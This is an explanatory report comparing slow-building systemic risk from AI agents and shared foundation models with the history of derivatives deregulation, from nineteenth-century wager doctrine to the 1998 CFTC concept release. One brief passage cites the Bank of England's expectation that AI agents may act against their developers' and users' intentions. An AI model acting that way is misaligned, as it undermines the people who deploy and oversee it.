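# Slow-building systemic risk from AI deployment and the lessons of derivatives regulation

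## What is systemic risk, and how can it grow unnoticed?

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads and stops the whole from working. The idea comes from finance. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026), it gained acceptance after the Great Depression, when local bank failures set off others elsewhere, and entered official policy with a central bankers' report in 1990. The financial crisis of 2008 made the phrase common.

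Derivatives, a family of financial contracts, contributed to that crisis, though economists dispute how much. The derivatives market had grown over decades through many small legal and commercial changes, few of which looked dangerous on their own. AI now raises a similar worry, because firms are handing tasks to AI systems that act with little supervision, and many of those firms depend on the same few models. Judging whether the two cases are alike requires some terms from finance, AI and political science.

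### Two legal meanings of one phrase

European law contains two definitions of systemic risk. The older one governs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which the EU created after the 2008 crisis to watch over the financial system as a whole. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), in its current wording, defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy, meaning production, jobs and trade outside finance. A bank collapse that ruins only the bank's own shareholders does not qualify, because the damage has to reach people outside finance. The definition excludes no type of firm or market, since any of them may matter to some degree.

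The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "systemic risk" differently. Its *Article 3* defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The typical worry is that a very capable model could help a small group build a weapon, which could happen even if firms did not depend on one another.

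Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act's approach is too narrow. They argue that research on systemic risk in finance concentrates on how the parts interact, whereas the Act starts from the properties of a single part. A modest model deep in critical infrastructure could fall outside the rules while a huge model that hardly anyone uses is covered. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act, narrows this gap somewhat by also letting a model qualify through its market reach. But the recital is still based on the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The financial meaning is the useful one for a slow build-up of risk across many firms, because it concerns the connections between firms rather than the capabilities of any one model.

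### Derivatives, and what their size means

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a price or a borrower's default. For example, a farmer and a buyer might agree in spring on a price for the autumn harvest. Businesses use derivatives to shed risks, and traders use them to bet. One side's gain is the other side's loss, so the contract transfers risk but does not remove it.

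In a swap, two parties agree to exchange streams of payments for a set period. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a floating interest rate, one that moves with the market, and fears a rise. It agrees with a bank to pay a fixed 5% a year on $100 million and to receive the floating rate on the same sum. If the floating rate is 4%, the company owes $5 million a year and the bank owes $4 million, so the company pays the bank the $1 million difference. If the floating rate rises to 7%, the bank pays the company a net $2 million a year, so the loan still costs the company 5%.

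The $100 million is the notional amount, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments. Neither side ever hands it over. Totals of notional amounts, such as the $683 trillion that Lockwood (2020) cites for 2008 in *From bombs to boons*, are therefore far larger than the sums anyone stands to lose. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution that serves central banks and gathers statistics for them, treats gross market value as the more meaningful guide to the amounts at risk in its *OTC derivatives statistics at end-December 2014*. Gross market value is the cost of replacing the contracts at current prices. For the swap above, with five years left to run and the floating rate likely to stay at 4%, it would be a little under $5 million.

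With some derivatives, however, the notional amount is the possible payout. A credit default swap (CDS), for example, pays out if a named borrower defaults. The buyer pays a regular fee, much like an insurance premium, and the seller promises to cover the loss. A firm that has sold protection on $100 million of bonds may have to pay as much as $100 million, quite possibly when other borrowers are failing too.

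When derivatives trade on an exchange, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller, records both positions and collects money against losses every day. Other derivatives are over-the-counter (OTC) contracts, which two parties agree privately. Without a clearing house, each party to an OTC contract bears the risk that the other will fail, and outsiders may not know that the contract exists. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2025) explains that a regulated firm's balance sheet shows only the market value of a credit default swap (CDS), while the payment the firm may one day owe can be many times larger.

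### Why sound firms can add up to an unsound system

In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the BIS, Andrew Crockett (2000) argued that a financial system can be unsound even if every bank in it seems sound. He said that supervisors, who have traditionally looked at banks one by one, were committing a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what holds for each part must hold for the whole. A single bank that tightens its lending in a recession is being prudent, but when all banks do it, businesses lose their credit, the recession deepens and the banks' existing borrowers start to default. Selling an asset when its price falls is also prudent for one bank but harmful when all banks do it. Supervisors who examine each bank separately would miss these problems because they would find no error to correct at any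 one bank.

Crockett thought financial crises more often arise when many institutions are exposed to the same risk and suffer from it together than when one failure causes the next. He granted that such chains of failures happen, and people often picture a crisis that way. He also observed that the usual measures of risk look best near the top of a boom, when asset prices are high and few loans go bad, even though debt has been building up. On his account, risk grows during the boom and only becomes visible in the downturn.

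Macroprudential oversight aims to protect the financial system as a whole, not each firm separately. Supervisors consider which institutions would fail together, which ones matter most to the economy, and whether the system is building up its defences while times are good, all of which firm-by-firm supervision leaves out. They can also tolerate single failures more readily, because an occasional bankruptcy does no great harm if it stays contained. Crockett admitted that he had exaggerated the contrast and that supervisors in 2000 already did some of both, but he suspected that the firm-by-firm view still predominated.

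An early-warning body is an institution whose job includes spotting system-wide risk before it causes harm. One example is the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which European Union law tasks with collecting information, ranking the risks it finds, issuing warnings and recommendations, and following up on them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which publishes the *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), does similar work for the United Kingdom.

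### What AI brings into the picture

A foundation model is a large general AI model on which many firms build their own products. One bank's customer-service assistant, another bank's fraud checks and an insurer's claims software may all run on the same model. The AI Act's term "general-purpose AI model" means nearly the same thing.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing trades or moving money, with little or no human approval of each step. The Bank of England noted in November 2026 that British financial firms are increasingly adopting such agents. It expects the risk of agents acting against their developers' and users' intentions to grow as the agents take on more complex tasks.

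Crockett's point about common exposure applies to AI in two forms, shared dependency and herding. Shared dependency means that many firms rely on one model, provider or component, so one fault affects them all. It can also arise without AI. The Bank of England pointed to recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft, each of which affected many firms at once. Britain already has a critical third party (CTP) regime, which lets financial regulators oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on. Herding means that many actors make the same move at the same time. It can happen even when every firm uses a different model, because models with similar training data or a similar design may react alike under stress, as Hacker and colleagues note.

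This report is about the risk that comes from using AI. It does not focus on the debt that finances AI companies, which the Bank of England lists among the weaknesses of financial markets, separately from the operational dangers of AI agents and common providers.

### Three ways a build-up goes unnoticed

A risk can grow unnoticed simply because nobody collects the data. This was roughly the case for OTC derivatives for much of the 1980s and 1990s. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* shows how slowly the figures arrived. The BIS survey of trading volumes began in 1986 with four countries and added interest rate derivatives only in 1995. Half-yearly figures on outstanding contracts started in 1998, and regular BIS figures on credit default swaps started at the end of 2004, less than three years before the crisis began. For AI, new British reporting rules take effect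 on 18 March 2027, and the Bank of England expects them to give regulators a better view of which outside suppliers financial firms share.

Data can also exist in pieces that nobody is responsible for combining. For example, each of twenty banks might tell its supervisor that it screens payments with a certain AI model and has a fallback with a second supplier. Each arrangement looks sensible on its own. Only someone who compared all twenty reports would see that the banks had chosen the same fallback, or that the fallback runs in the first supplier's data centre.

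People may also see a risk clearly and judge it acceptable. Lockwood found this when she read two decades of American speeches, testimony and official reports on derivatives. By the early 1990s regulators were acutely aware that OTC derivatives could add to systemic risk, but they decided that the contracts were useful for managing risk and good for the markets, and that a hands-off approach would serve the public. Lockwood cautions that we cannot learn from public documents what officials privately thought, but her evidence suggests that regulators did notice the risk. In such a case, people can still miss how far the risk grows after the decision. Crockett's remark about booms helps explain why, since a tolerant judgement made in good times will seem better confirmed with every year that nothing goes wrong.

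The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Reporting rules can supply missing data, and a body with a system-wide mandate can add up the risks across the system. Neither would have done much to persuade officials who already knew of the danger and had weighed it.

### Policy drift

Policy drift occurs when a rule's effect changes because the world changes while its text stays the same. The standard example is a minimum wage fixed in dollars, which buys less every year that prices rise. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) used the idea to explain how American social programmes could survive nearly intact on paper and still protect families from a shrinking share of the risks they faced. Some of this drift was inadvertent, but some was deliberate, because opponents who could not repeal a programme could still block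 every attempt to update it.

*The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) describes drift as a change that tends to be gradual and relatively hidden, in which the old rule keeps its authority even as its new effects create new problems. Open repeal is easier to notice because a legislature votes on a certain day and the text changes, so opponents know what to object to. The paper also distinguishes drift from two more active kinds of change. In conversion, officials reinterpret an existing rule to serve another purpose. In layering, they put a new rule on top of the old one, which changes how the old one works.

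Derivatives regulation offers examples of both repeal-like change and drift. The repeal-like change happened openly in 2000, when the US Congress passed a law that expressly kept the country's two main market regulators out of large parts of the derivatives market. The treatment of currency swaps in the 1980s looks more like drift. Research cited by Lockwood shows that they escaped rules written for futures, securities and loans because they did not fit those legal categories. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) calls this "categorical freezing" and distinguishes it from "interval freezing", in which a threshold stays fixed. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could become outdated in this second way, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of less computing. The threshold is already under scrutiny for revision.

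Policy drift is easier to allege than to prove. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015) warn in *Reassessing Policy Drift* that the concept requires strong evidence because it rests on inaction that is difficult to see. Someone who alleges drift has to show that the rule's effects changed and that changes in the outside world caused this, not just that the rule is old and the technology is new. To call the drift deliberate, they also have to identify who blocked an update.

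## Which legal changes let the derivatives market grow without oversight?

For much of the nineteenth century, an American trader who lost a bet on the price of wheat could often refuse to pay, because the courts would not enforce the contract. By 2005, American law enforced nearly any such bet between large firms and left most of them outside the main market regulators' oversight. It also let the winner seize collateral from a bankrupt loser while other creditors waited. Legislators, agencies, judges and the dealers' own trade association all contributed to these changes, some of them made in public and others in letters that few people outside banking read.

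### The old rule against enforcing bets

Nineteenth-century courts called a derivative a "difference contract", because the loser paid the difference between two prices and nobody delivered any goods. According to Lynn Stout's *Risk, Speculation, and OTC Derivatives* (2011), a court would enforce such a contract if a wheat farmer made it to guard against falling prices, since it paid out only when the farmer lost money on the crop. If two speculators with no wheat made the same contract, the court treated it as gambling. The US Supreme Court stated this doctrine in *Irwin v. Williar* (1884), calling such a deal "nothing more than a wager".

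The judges objected on economic as well as moral grounds. If two people with $1,000 each bet it all on a coin toss, one ends up with $2,000 and the other with nothing, so the bet creates a risk that neither faced before.

Speculators could still bet, but they could not rely on courts to enforce payment. According to Stout, this drove them to form private clubs, the futures and options exchanges, which required capital and collateral from members so that losers would pay. Courts came to accept trading on these exchanges. State legislatures then made off-exchange bets illegal as well as unenforceable, and Congress did the same for certain farm products in 1921 and 1936.

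Stout admires this arrangement and may overstate how clear it was. The doctrine depended on whether the parties had intended delivery, and either side could dispute that once the price had moved. A century later, this uncertainty worried banks because a customer with a large loss on a swap might claim it was a wager or an illegal futures contract and refuse to pay.

### 1974: a wider law with an exception for banks

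A future is a standardised contract to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. In 1974 Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to regulate futures. It also widened the 1936 law from a list of commodities to "all other goods and articles". Futures on all of these now had to trade on a licensed exchange. Read literally, the new wording threatened the market in which banks traded currencies with one another.

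At the Treasury Department's request, Congress passed the Treasury Amendment, which exempted foreign currency, government securities and a few other financial instruments from the law unless they traded on an organised exchange. The Treasury argued that bank supervisors already watched this market and that its participants were professionals. The amendment listed types of transaction rather than types of investor, but Lockwood treats it as the point when the law began to separate "sophisticated" investors, who could do without protection, from everybody else.

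Congress did this openly, for a limited purpose. The modern swap market did not yet exist, and the exception did not mention swaps.

### Swaps that fitted no category

Swaps became common in the early 1980s, after a well-known currency swap between IBM and the World Bank in 1981. Lawyers found them hard to classify. An interest rate swap resembled a pair of loans, but neither side lent the other money. A swap's value moved with the market, like that of a future, but the two parties negotiated the terms privately. It also didn't look much like a security, since no company had issued it to investors.

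The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated commercial banks, which take deposits and lend, from investment banks, which deal in securities. A swap was neither a deposit nor a security, so both kinds of bank could deal in it. In *Derivatives and Deregulation* (2014), a history of interest rate and currency swaps, Funk and Hirschman argue that this ambiguity let swaps undermine the separation before Congress repealed the Act's main provisions in 1999. In the Carlson School's *Did the Repeal of Glass-Steagall Lead to a Financial Crisis?*, Funk adds that a rule nobody updates can work against its original purpose and give some firms an unfair advantage.

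The history of swaps is a good example of policy drift, with a new product as the outside change. The banking scholar Arthur Wilmarth puts more weight on deliberate action. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Was Glass-Steagall's Demise Both Inevitable and Unimportant?* (2018), he contends that the industry attacked the Glass-Steagall Act with help from federal agencies and courts. Both accounts can be right about different years. Swaps didn't fit the existing categories when they first appeared, but by the late 1980s a federal agency was deciding, through a series of letters, what banks could do with them.

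### A private contract and a British statute

Lawyers had to write a long contract for each early swap. In 1985 a group of dealers formed what is now the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), and in 1987 it published a standard contract, later known as the ISDA Master Agreement. Two firms sign it once and then need only a short confirmation for each new trade.

If one side fails, the agreement also ends all trades between the two firms at once, and the parties combine what they owe each other into one sum, a process called close-out netting. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $50 million on one swap and B owes A $45 million on another. If B goes bankrupt, A pays $5 million. Without netting, A might have to pay the full $50 million and then wait with B's other creditors for a fraction of its $45 million.

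ISDA was making rules for a market that public authorities had mostly left alone. Lockwood argues that its contract helped to hold off public regulation by making the market appear able to govern itself. She also reports the legal scholar Frank Partnoy's harsher view that ISDA's lawyers designed the contract to evade federal regulation and state common law. Awrey (2012) argues in *Toward a Supply-Side Theory of Financial Innovation* that policymakers who already trusted markets saw bodies such as ISDA as confirmation that the state need only protect property and enforce contracts.

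That last task was large, and it distinguishes ISDA from the old exchanges. The exchanges had to police their members because the courts would not help, whereas ISDA let the parties negotiate how much collateral to post, if any, and relied on the courts to make losers pay.

The Master Agreement provides for either English or New York law, so the market depended heavily on what those two legal systems would enforce. English law had treated wagers as void since 1845, which left doubt about whether derivatives were enforceable. The Financial Services Act 1986, part of Margaret Thatcher's wider financial reforms, removed that doubt by making financial derivatives enforceable, whether they traded on an exchange or privately. The Act left most supervision to five industry bodies, although rules against fraud and manipulation still applied. Lockwood calls the British response quick and decisive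 compared with the long American debate.

Legal certainty in London gave American dealers a good argument at home. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this argument in *Derivatives Regulation*, where it claims that unclear law and overlapping regulators raise costs and encourage firms to move their business abroad. The argument served the dealers' interests, but legal uncertainty was a real danger because a contract that a court might void is a poor hedge.

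### The CFTC steps back, 1989 and 1993

After 1974, a swap that counted as a future was illegal unless it traded on an exchange. The CFTC at first treated interest rate swaps as outside its jurisdiction. Stout recounts that the agency then tried to reassert its authority and met heavy resistance from Wall Street.

In 1989 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published a policy statement saying it would not regulate most swaps as futures if they met certain conditions. The parties had to tailor the terms to their own needs, use the swap in their line of business and not market it to the general public. They also could not put it through a clearing house or routinely rely on daily margin payments to remove the risk of default. The CFTC was trying to distinguish swaps from exchange-traded futures, but its conditions meant that a dealer who wanted legal safety could not use a clearing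 house, the main device exchanges used to contain a member's failure.

A policy statement describes how an agency will behave but does not bind a judge, so a customer with a heavy loss could still argue in court that the swap was an illegal future. Congress responded in 1992 by giving the CFTC power to exempt contracts without first deciding whether they were futures, and by shielding the exempted contracts from state gambling laws. In January 1993 the CFTC used this power to exempt swaps between banks, large companies and other substantial parties. It kept its authority over fraud and manipulation, and the exemption, like the policy statement, did not cover contracts that relied on a clearing house.

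Both decisions went through the CFTC's public procedures, and specialists followed them closely. The 1993 exemption still left some doubt about swaps linked to individual shares or corporate bonds, which the CFTC had no power to exempt fully.

### How "the business of banking" grew

The CFTC's decisions concerned the contracts, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, decided whether those banks could deal in them. The National Bank Act of 1863 lists five activities that national banks may carry out, including taking deposits and making loans, and also grants them whatever "incidental powers" they need for "the business of banking". It does not define that business or mention derivatives.

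A bank that wanted to try something new would write to the OCC to ask whether the Act allowed it, and the OCC's lawyers would reply in an interpretive letter. Saule Omarova's *The Quiet Metamorphosis* (2009) examines the letters on derivatives from the mid-1980s to the end of 2008. Her summary, reprinted in Legal History Blog's *Omarova on How Derivatives Changed the 'Business of Banking'* (2009), describes these letters as the main source of US commercial banks' legal authority to deal in derivatives. She argues that the OCC gradually expanded "the business of banking" to cover dealing in every form of financial risk, and that legal scholars largely failed to notice.

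The OCC's *Interpretive Letter #961* (2003) lists many of the steps in a footnote. In 1987 the OCC let a bank act as a party to commodity price swaps with its customers. In another letter, the OCC explains the cautious way to do this, which is the "perfectly matched" transaction. Suppose an airline wants to fix the price it pays for fuel and an oil producer wants to fix the price it receives. The bank signs a swap with each. The payments offset each other, and the bank keeps a small margin. A change in the oil price hurts the bank only if one of the customers fails to pay.

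In 1990 the OCC let a bank sign the airline's swap without an offsetting swap with an oil producer, and cover the price risk with exchange-traded futures instead. By 1992 a bank could manage all its commodity swaps as one portfolio and hedge them with other swaps or private options. In letters from 1993 and 1995, the OCC let banks hold physical commodities as a hedge, and in a 1994 letter it approved swaps on shares and share indexes. By 2002 it had also approved contracts based on electricity prices.

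The legal reasoning also changed. In 1994 the OCC had classed swaps as incidental to taking deposits and lending. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that "the business of banking" was wider than the five listed activities, and the OCC later decided that swaps were part of that business in their own right. This had large consequences because, under the courts' test, a bank may do whatever is "convenient" or "useful" to the business of banking. Once swaps were part of that business, anything useful for dealing in swaps could qualify as well.

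### One letter, step by step

James Leach, the chairman of the House banking committee, had complained about a decision the OCC made for three unnamed banks. The OCC (2000) wrote to him on 8 September 2000 and issued the same text five days later as *Interpretive Letter No. 892* (2000).

The three banks already dealt in equity swaps, which give a customer the return on shares the customer does not own. In a swap on $10 million of a company's shares, the bank agreed to pay the customer any rise in their value, plus dividends, and the customer agreed to pay the bank interest on $10 million and any fall in value. To avoid betting against its customer, the bank made an offsetting contract with a sister company that was not a bank, and the sister company bought $10 million of the shares. If the shares rose by $1 million, the sister company passed its gain to the bank, which passed it to the customer.

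The banks wanted to drop the sister company and buy the shares themselves. They told the OCC that this would save on staff, keep the profits in the bank, and cut interest costs, because a bank could borrow more cheaply than its holding company. But in 1933, as part of Glass-Steagall, Congress had added a sentence to the National Bank Act providing that "nothing herein contained shall authorize the purchase" of shares by a bank for its own account.

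The OCC's lawyers relied on earlier letters to argue that banks could buy shares to hedge equity swaps. In 1988 the OCC had let a bank offer a deposit whose interest followed the S&P 500 share index. In 1994 it had described swaps as, in some respects, direct descendants of deposit contracts, because a customer's payments resemble a deposit and the bank's resemble interest. The lawyers concluded that equity swaps were banking, and that hedging them was too, because a bank has to manage the risks of its banking business. Buying the actual shares was the cheapest and most accurate hedge, so they considered it "convenient" and "useful" and therefore an incidental power.

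The lawyers still had to interpret the sentence from 1933. After studying bills from 1932 and an amendment of 1935, they concluded that Congress had only meant to clarify that a new power to buy bonds did not extend to shares. On their reading, the sentence did not stop a bank from holding shares if another part of the Act gave it the authority, and they had just found that authority in the incidental powers.

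The OCC allowed the banks to hold shares only as hedges, and no more than 5% of any class of a company's stock. Any other bank would need its examiner's approval and proof that it could manage the risk. The OCC could also fairly point out that the banking group already held these shares, and that dropping the mirror contracts would remove a source of errors. The letter does not look reckless, but it allowed banks to buy shares for their own account under a statute that appeared to withhold that power, and Congress had not amended the statute.

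The OCC had told the three banks of its decision privately, "as a supervisory matter", and stressed to Leach that other national banks had no such permission. Yet within three years it was citing the decision as a precedent. In Letter 961, it relied partly on its approval of the share hedges to let another bank trade options on shares taken from borrowers who could not repay. The OCC later received a request to hold preferred stock and convertible securities as hedges, which also cited Letter 892.

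The OCC told Leach that a 1999 statute confirmed its position, because the accompanying congressional report listed swaps among the "activities in which banks have traditionally engaged". The OCC had issued its first letter on commodity swaps only twelve years before the statute.

The letters applied only to national banks, so they cannot explain why investment banks and insurers built up large derivatives businesses. The OCC could also still change course. In *Industrial and Commercial Metals* (2016), it declared that dealing in industrial metals was not part of the business of banking, 21 years after a letter had allowed some of it. The OCC noted that this broadly followed recommendations from a Senate inquiry. In 2020 it proposed a short regulation that would codify "decades of interpretations" on derivatives, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses OCC's Proposed Updates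 to Digital Banking, Bank Activity Rules* (2020).

The OCC still issues such letters. Orrick's *OCC grants exemption permitting merger of bank and affiliate's fixed income derivatives* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the OCC let a national bank absorb a sister company's business in bond and interest rate derivatives by exempting the bank from limits on dealings between the two companies. Pryor Cashman's *OCC Greenlights Riskless Principal Crypto Trades for National Banks* describes another letter, in which the OCC allowed banks to buy crypto-assets from one customer and immediately resell them to another. The OCC classed these matched trades as part of "the business of banking", much as it had once classed matched swaps.

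### The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000

By the late 1990s the legal standing of swaps depended on piecemeal agency decisions. In 1999 a working group that included the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the CFTC recommended that Congress pass a law to settle it. The House passed a first version by 377 votes to 4 in October 2000. The final version became law that December as part of a large spending bill, with little separate debate.

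The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (CFMA) removed most financial derivatives from the CFTC's jurisdiction if the parties were "eligible contract participants", a group that included banks, companies with more than $10 million in assets and wealthy individuals. It gave privately negotiated energy and metals contracts a somewhat narrower exemption. The Act also barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, from imposing registration or reporting rules on swaps, though the SEC could still pursue fraud in swaps based on securities. The Act allowed clearing houses to handle OTC derivatives but did not require traders to use them.

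Under other provisions of the CFMA, eligible parties could no longer escape a contract merely because it failed to meet the terms of an exemption. The act also overrode state laws on gambling and bucket shops, businesses where customers bet on prices without buying anything, though states could still apply their general laws against fraud. Congress had granted a similar override for exempted swaps in 1992, and the CFMA extended it to the much wider range of contracts it excluded from regulation. A firm with no stake in a company's survival could now bet that the company would default and expect a court to enforce the bet. Stout says this essentially reversed the old common-law rule, and she blames it for much of the crisis that followed.

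The CFMA's practical effect is less clear. Stout cites BIS figures showing that the notional amount of OTC derivatives rose nearly sevenfold (Stout writes "nearly tenfold"), from about $88 trillion at the end of 1999, before the Act, to almost $600 trillion in 2008. But the market was already enormous under the exemptions of the 1990s. The CFMA probably mattered most for newer products, such as credit default swaps, whose legal position had been weaker. It also prevented regulators from changing their minds without going back to Congress.

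Awrey calls American policy in these years "non-interventionist" but notes that, paradoxically, it required repeated action by the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and other banking regulators, who undercut each attempt to increase oversight.

### Bankruptcy law, widened in 2005

When an American company goes bankrupt, the law normally freezes its creditors' claims. A lender with a mortgage on the company's factory cannot seize it immediately, because the court needs time to see whether the business can survive. Derivatives have long had an exception, and in 1990 Congress gave swaps a broad one that let the bankrupt company's counterparty end the contract, net what the two sides owed and sell any collateral it held without waiting.

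Congress enlarged this exception in a 2005 bankruptcy reform. It broadened the definition of a swap to name credit default swaps, among others, made it easier to net different kinds of contract against one another, and extended similar protection to more short-term loans backed by mortgage securities. Suppose a failed firm owes a swap dealer and an ordinary lender $10 million each, and each holds $8 million of the firm's bonds as collateral. The dealer can sell its bonds that afternoon, but the lender has to wait, perhaps for months, even if the price is falling.

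The campaigner Ellen Brown (2024) calls this "super-priority" in *How Unelected Regulators Unleashed the Derivatives Monster*, but she overstates the law when she writes that derivative claims come first in a bankruptcy. The dealer in the example is an ordinary creditor for the remaining $2 million, though being able to end contracts early is often worth as much as a higher rank.

Supporters of the exception wanted to stop one failure from causing others by letting a failed firm's trading partners close their positions quickly. But a dealer who can always close its positions first has less reason to check whether its partner is sound. If many dealers do this together, their sales of collateral can push prices down for everyone. Nearly all of the years of public argument over the 2005 reform concerned consumers with credit card and medical debts.

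### Quiet changes and open ones

These changes were of five types, and some combined two of them.

| Change | Type | Who decided | How publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury Amendment, 1974 | Exemption | Congress, at the Treasury's request | Open, with little opposition |
| Swaps under Glass-Steagall, early 1980s | Drift | Nobody in particular | Quiet |
| Financial Services Act, 1986 | Override of gambling law | UK Parliament | Open, within a larger reform |
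| ISDA standard contract, from 1987 | Private standard | Dealers | Known to the industry, with no public vote |
| OCC letters, 1987–2008 | Reinterpretation | Agency lawyers | Quiet, with some letters unpublished |
| CFTC policy statement, 1989 | Reinterpretation | CFTC | Open, mainly to specialists |
| CFTC swaps exemption, 1993 | Exemption, with override of state gambling laws | CFTC, using a new power from Congress | Open, mainly to specialists |
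| CFMA, 2000 | Exemption and override | Congress | Fought over beforehand, then passed with little debate |
| Bankruptcy reform, 2005 | Override of ordinary bankruptcy rules | Congress | Open, but the fight was about consumers |

Of these changes, only the drift and the OCC letters would have been hard for outsiders to see, and even the letters drew a protest from Leach in 2000. Most of the others were on the public record from the start. The opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2005 or 2006 openly credited Congress with a role in the growth of the market, which had passed $200 trillion by some estimates. It also quoted Alan Greenspan, the head of the Federal Reserve, on how much derivatives had strengthened the financial system.

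Even when a change was published, people outside the industry did not necessarily contest it. Of the changes in the table, only the CFMA followed a major political fight about derivatives themselves, which began in 1998 when the CFTC proposed to reconsider how it regulated them. Earlier decisions had by then made this risky, because contracts worth tens of trillions of dollars in notional terms relied on the understanding that swaps were not illegal futures. Reopening the question could cast doubt on many of these contracts at once, so the market's size had become a reason to leave it alone.

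## Who warned about derivatives, and could anyone have stopped the build-up?

In January 1992 Gerald Corrigan, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told New York bankers to take a "very, very hard look" at their off-balance-sheet activities, which included swaps. "I hope this sounds like a warning, because it is," he said. The market in interest rate swaps had reached several trillion dollars, and Corrigan could not see why so many borrowers would want to exchange fixed payments for floating ones, or the reverse. He suspected that some were using swaps in ways a cautious banker would not accept.

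Bankers and journalists took it as one. Lockwood recounts that one of Corrigan's deputies then wrote to the heads of all the New York banks about basic weaknesses in their controls over derivatives trading. That September the trade magazine *Institutional Investor* put a globe with a lit fuse on its cover and described how a crisis might unfold. In its scenario, several large dealers build up similar positions and hedge them with similar models, all of which assume there will be buyers when the dealers need to sell. The buyers disappear, one bank defaults, and the losses spread to the others. Mary Schapiro, a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had raised much the same worry about similar hedging strategies in 1991.

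Others thought the alarm exaggerated. The SEC's chairman, Richard Breeden, pointed out that 2,500 banks had recently failed because of ordinary bad loans, and that swaps were far from doing comparable damage. One of his commissioners, J. Carter Beese, said in 1993 that the OTC market had done more than anything else in years to raise the chance of a meltdown spreading from one part of finance to another. But he thought that dealers and their customers, not regulators, should manage the problem.

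### Two reports with different advice

The Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, officials and economists, published its study of derivatives in July 1993. Market participants carried out the study to answer regulators' concerns. They advised dealers to value their positions at market prices, test them against extreme conditions, use contracts with close-out netting and keep the staff who measured risk separate from the traders. They wanted governments to remove legal uncertainty and give guidance on accounting, but otherwise to hold back, because new rules might discourage firms from building their own risk systems. They argued that systemic risk arises from ordinary market activity and is hard to eliminate without curtailing that activity.

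In May 1994, Congress heard a warning from its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). In *Financial Derivatives*, his testimony as head of the GAO, Bowsher (1994) said that 15 major dealers with extensive links to one another handled much of the American over-the-counter (OTC) business. Seven banks accounted for more than 90% of all derivatives activity at US banks. He warned that if one large dealer failed or suddenly stopped trading, the others could be in trouble too, and taxpayers might have to pay for a rescue.

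The GAO also found a gap in supervision. Bank regulators could examine everything a banking group did, but the SEC had little authority over the separate companies that securities firms used to deal in OTC derivatives. Insurers' derivatives companies had no federal supervisor. Yet from 1990 to 1992, derivatives activity grew by 100% at insurers and 77% at securities firms, compared with 41% at banks.

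Bowsher agreed with the Group of Thirty that a firm's own board was primarily responsible for managing its risks, and he praised the industry's recommendations. But he noted that nobody could make all the major dealers follow them. The GAO therefore asked Congress to require federal safety and soundness regulation of every major dealer, starting with the companies that no federal agency supervised. Lockwood's statement that the GAO left risk management to the industry understates how much regulation the GAO wanted.

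Congress did not pass such a law. In March 1995 six large securities firms, calling themselves the Derivatives Policy Group, published a voluntary framework they had developed with the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). They promised to measure their risks with their own models, have the models checked and report regularly to regulators.

GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994) recommended federal regulation of derivatives dealers. That recommendation is now marked "Closed – Not Implemented", with a note explaining that the voluntary framework, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had removed the urgency. The report also called for a central record, open to all regulators, of how much the large dealers owed one another. The regulators replied that they shared information informally when they needed it and that centralised data would cost too much. They did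 adopt other proposals, including tougher capital standards for banks. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996) acknowledged the progress but found that many of GAO's earlier concerns remained valid.

### Why Orange County did not change policy

Orange County in California went bankrupt in December 1994. Its treasurer, Robert Citron, had borrowed heavily to bet that interest rates would fall, partly through interest rate swaps. Rates rose, and the county lost $2 billion, according to Lockwood. Congress held hearings, but regulators blamed Citron and the county's weak controls. Some commentators took the lack of wider damage as evidence that derivatives did not need system-wide regulation.

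That inference was weak because the GAO had warned about the failure of a large dealer, which had not happened. Orange County was a customer that had made a bad bet, and its loss did not threaten the dealers.

Officials interpreted other losses in the same way. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after a trader, Nick Leeson, concealed huge losses. He had been trading futures on exchanges, so the case offered little evidence about the OTC market. Procter & Gamble and Gibson Greetings lost money on swaps they had bought from Bankers Trust, and the SEC and CFTC brought a fraud case over the Gibson sales. By 1997 the GAO had counted 360 substantial losses by users of derivatives, and 58% involved complaints about how dealers had sold the contracts. These cases were good reasons to police sales and supervise traders, but they revealed little about whether the system could survive a shock.

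### The CFTC asks 75 questions

Brooksley Born became chair of the CFTC in 1996. On 7 May 1998 the agency issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a concept release containing 75 questions. Regulators use concept releases to gather information before deciding whether to propose any rules. The CFTC asked how the market had changed since the swaps exemption of 1993, whether to allow clearing houses for swaps, and whether dealers should have to register, hold capital, keep records or report their trades. It also asked whether the industry could regulate some of this itself.

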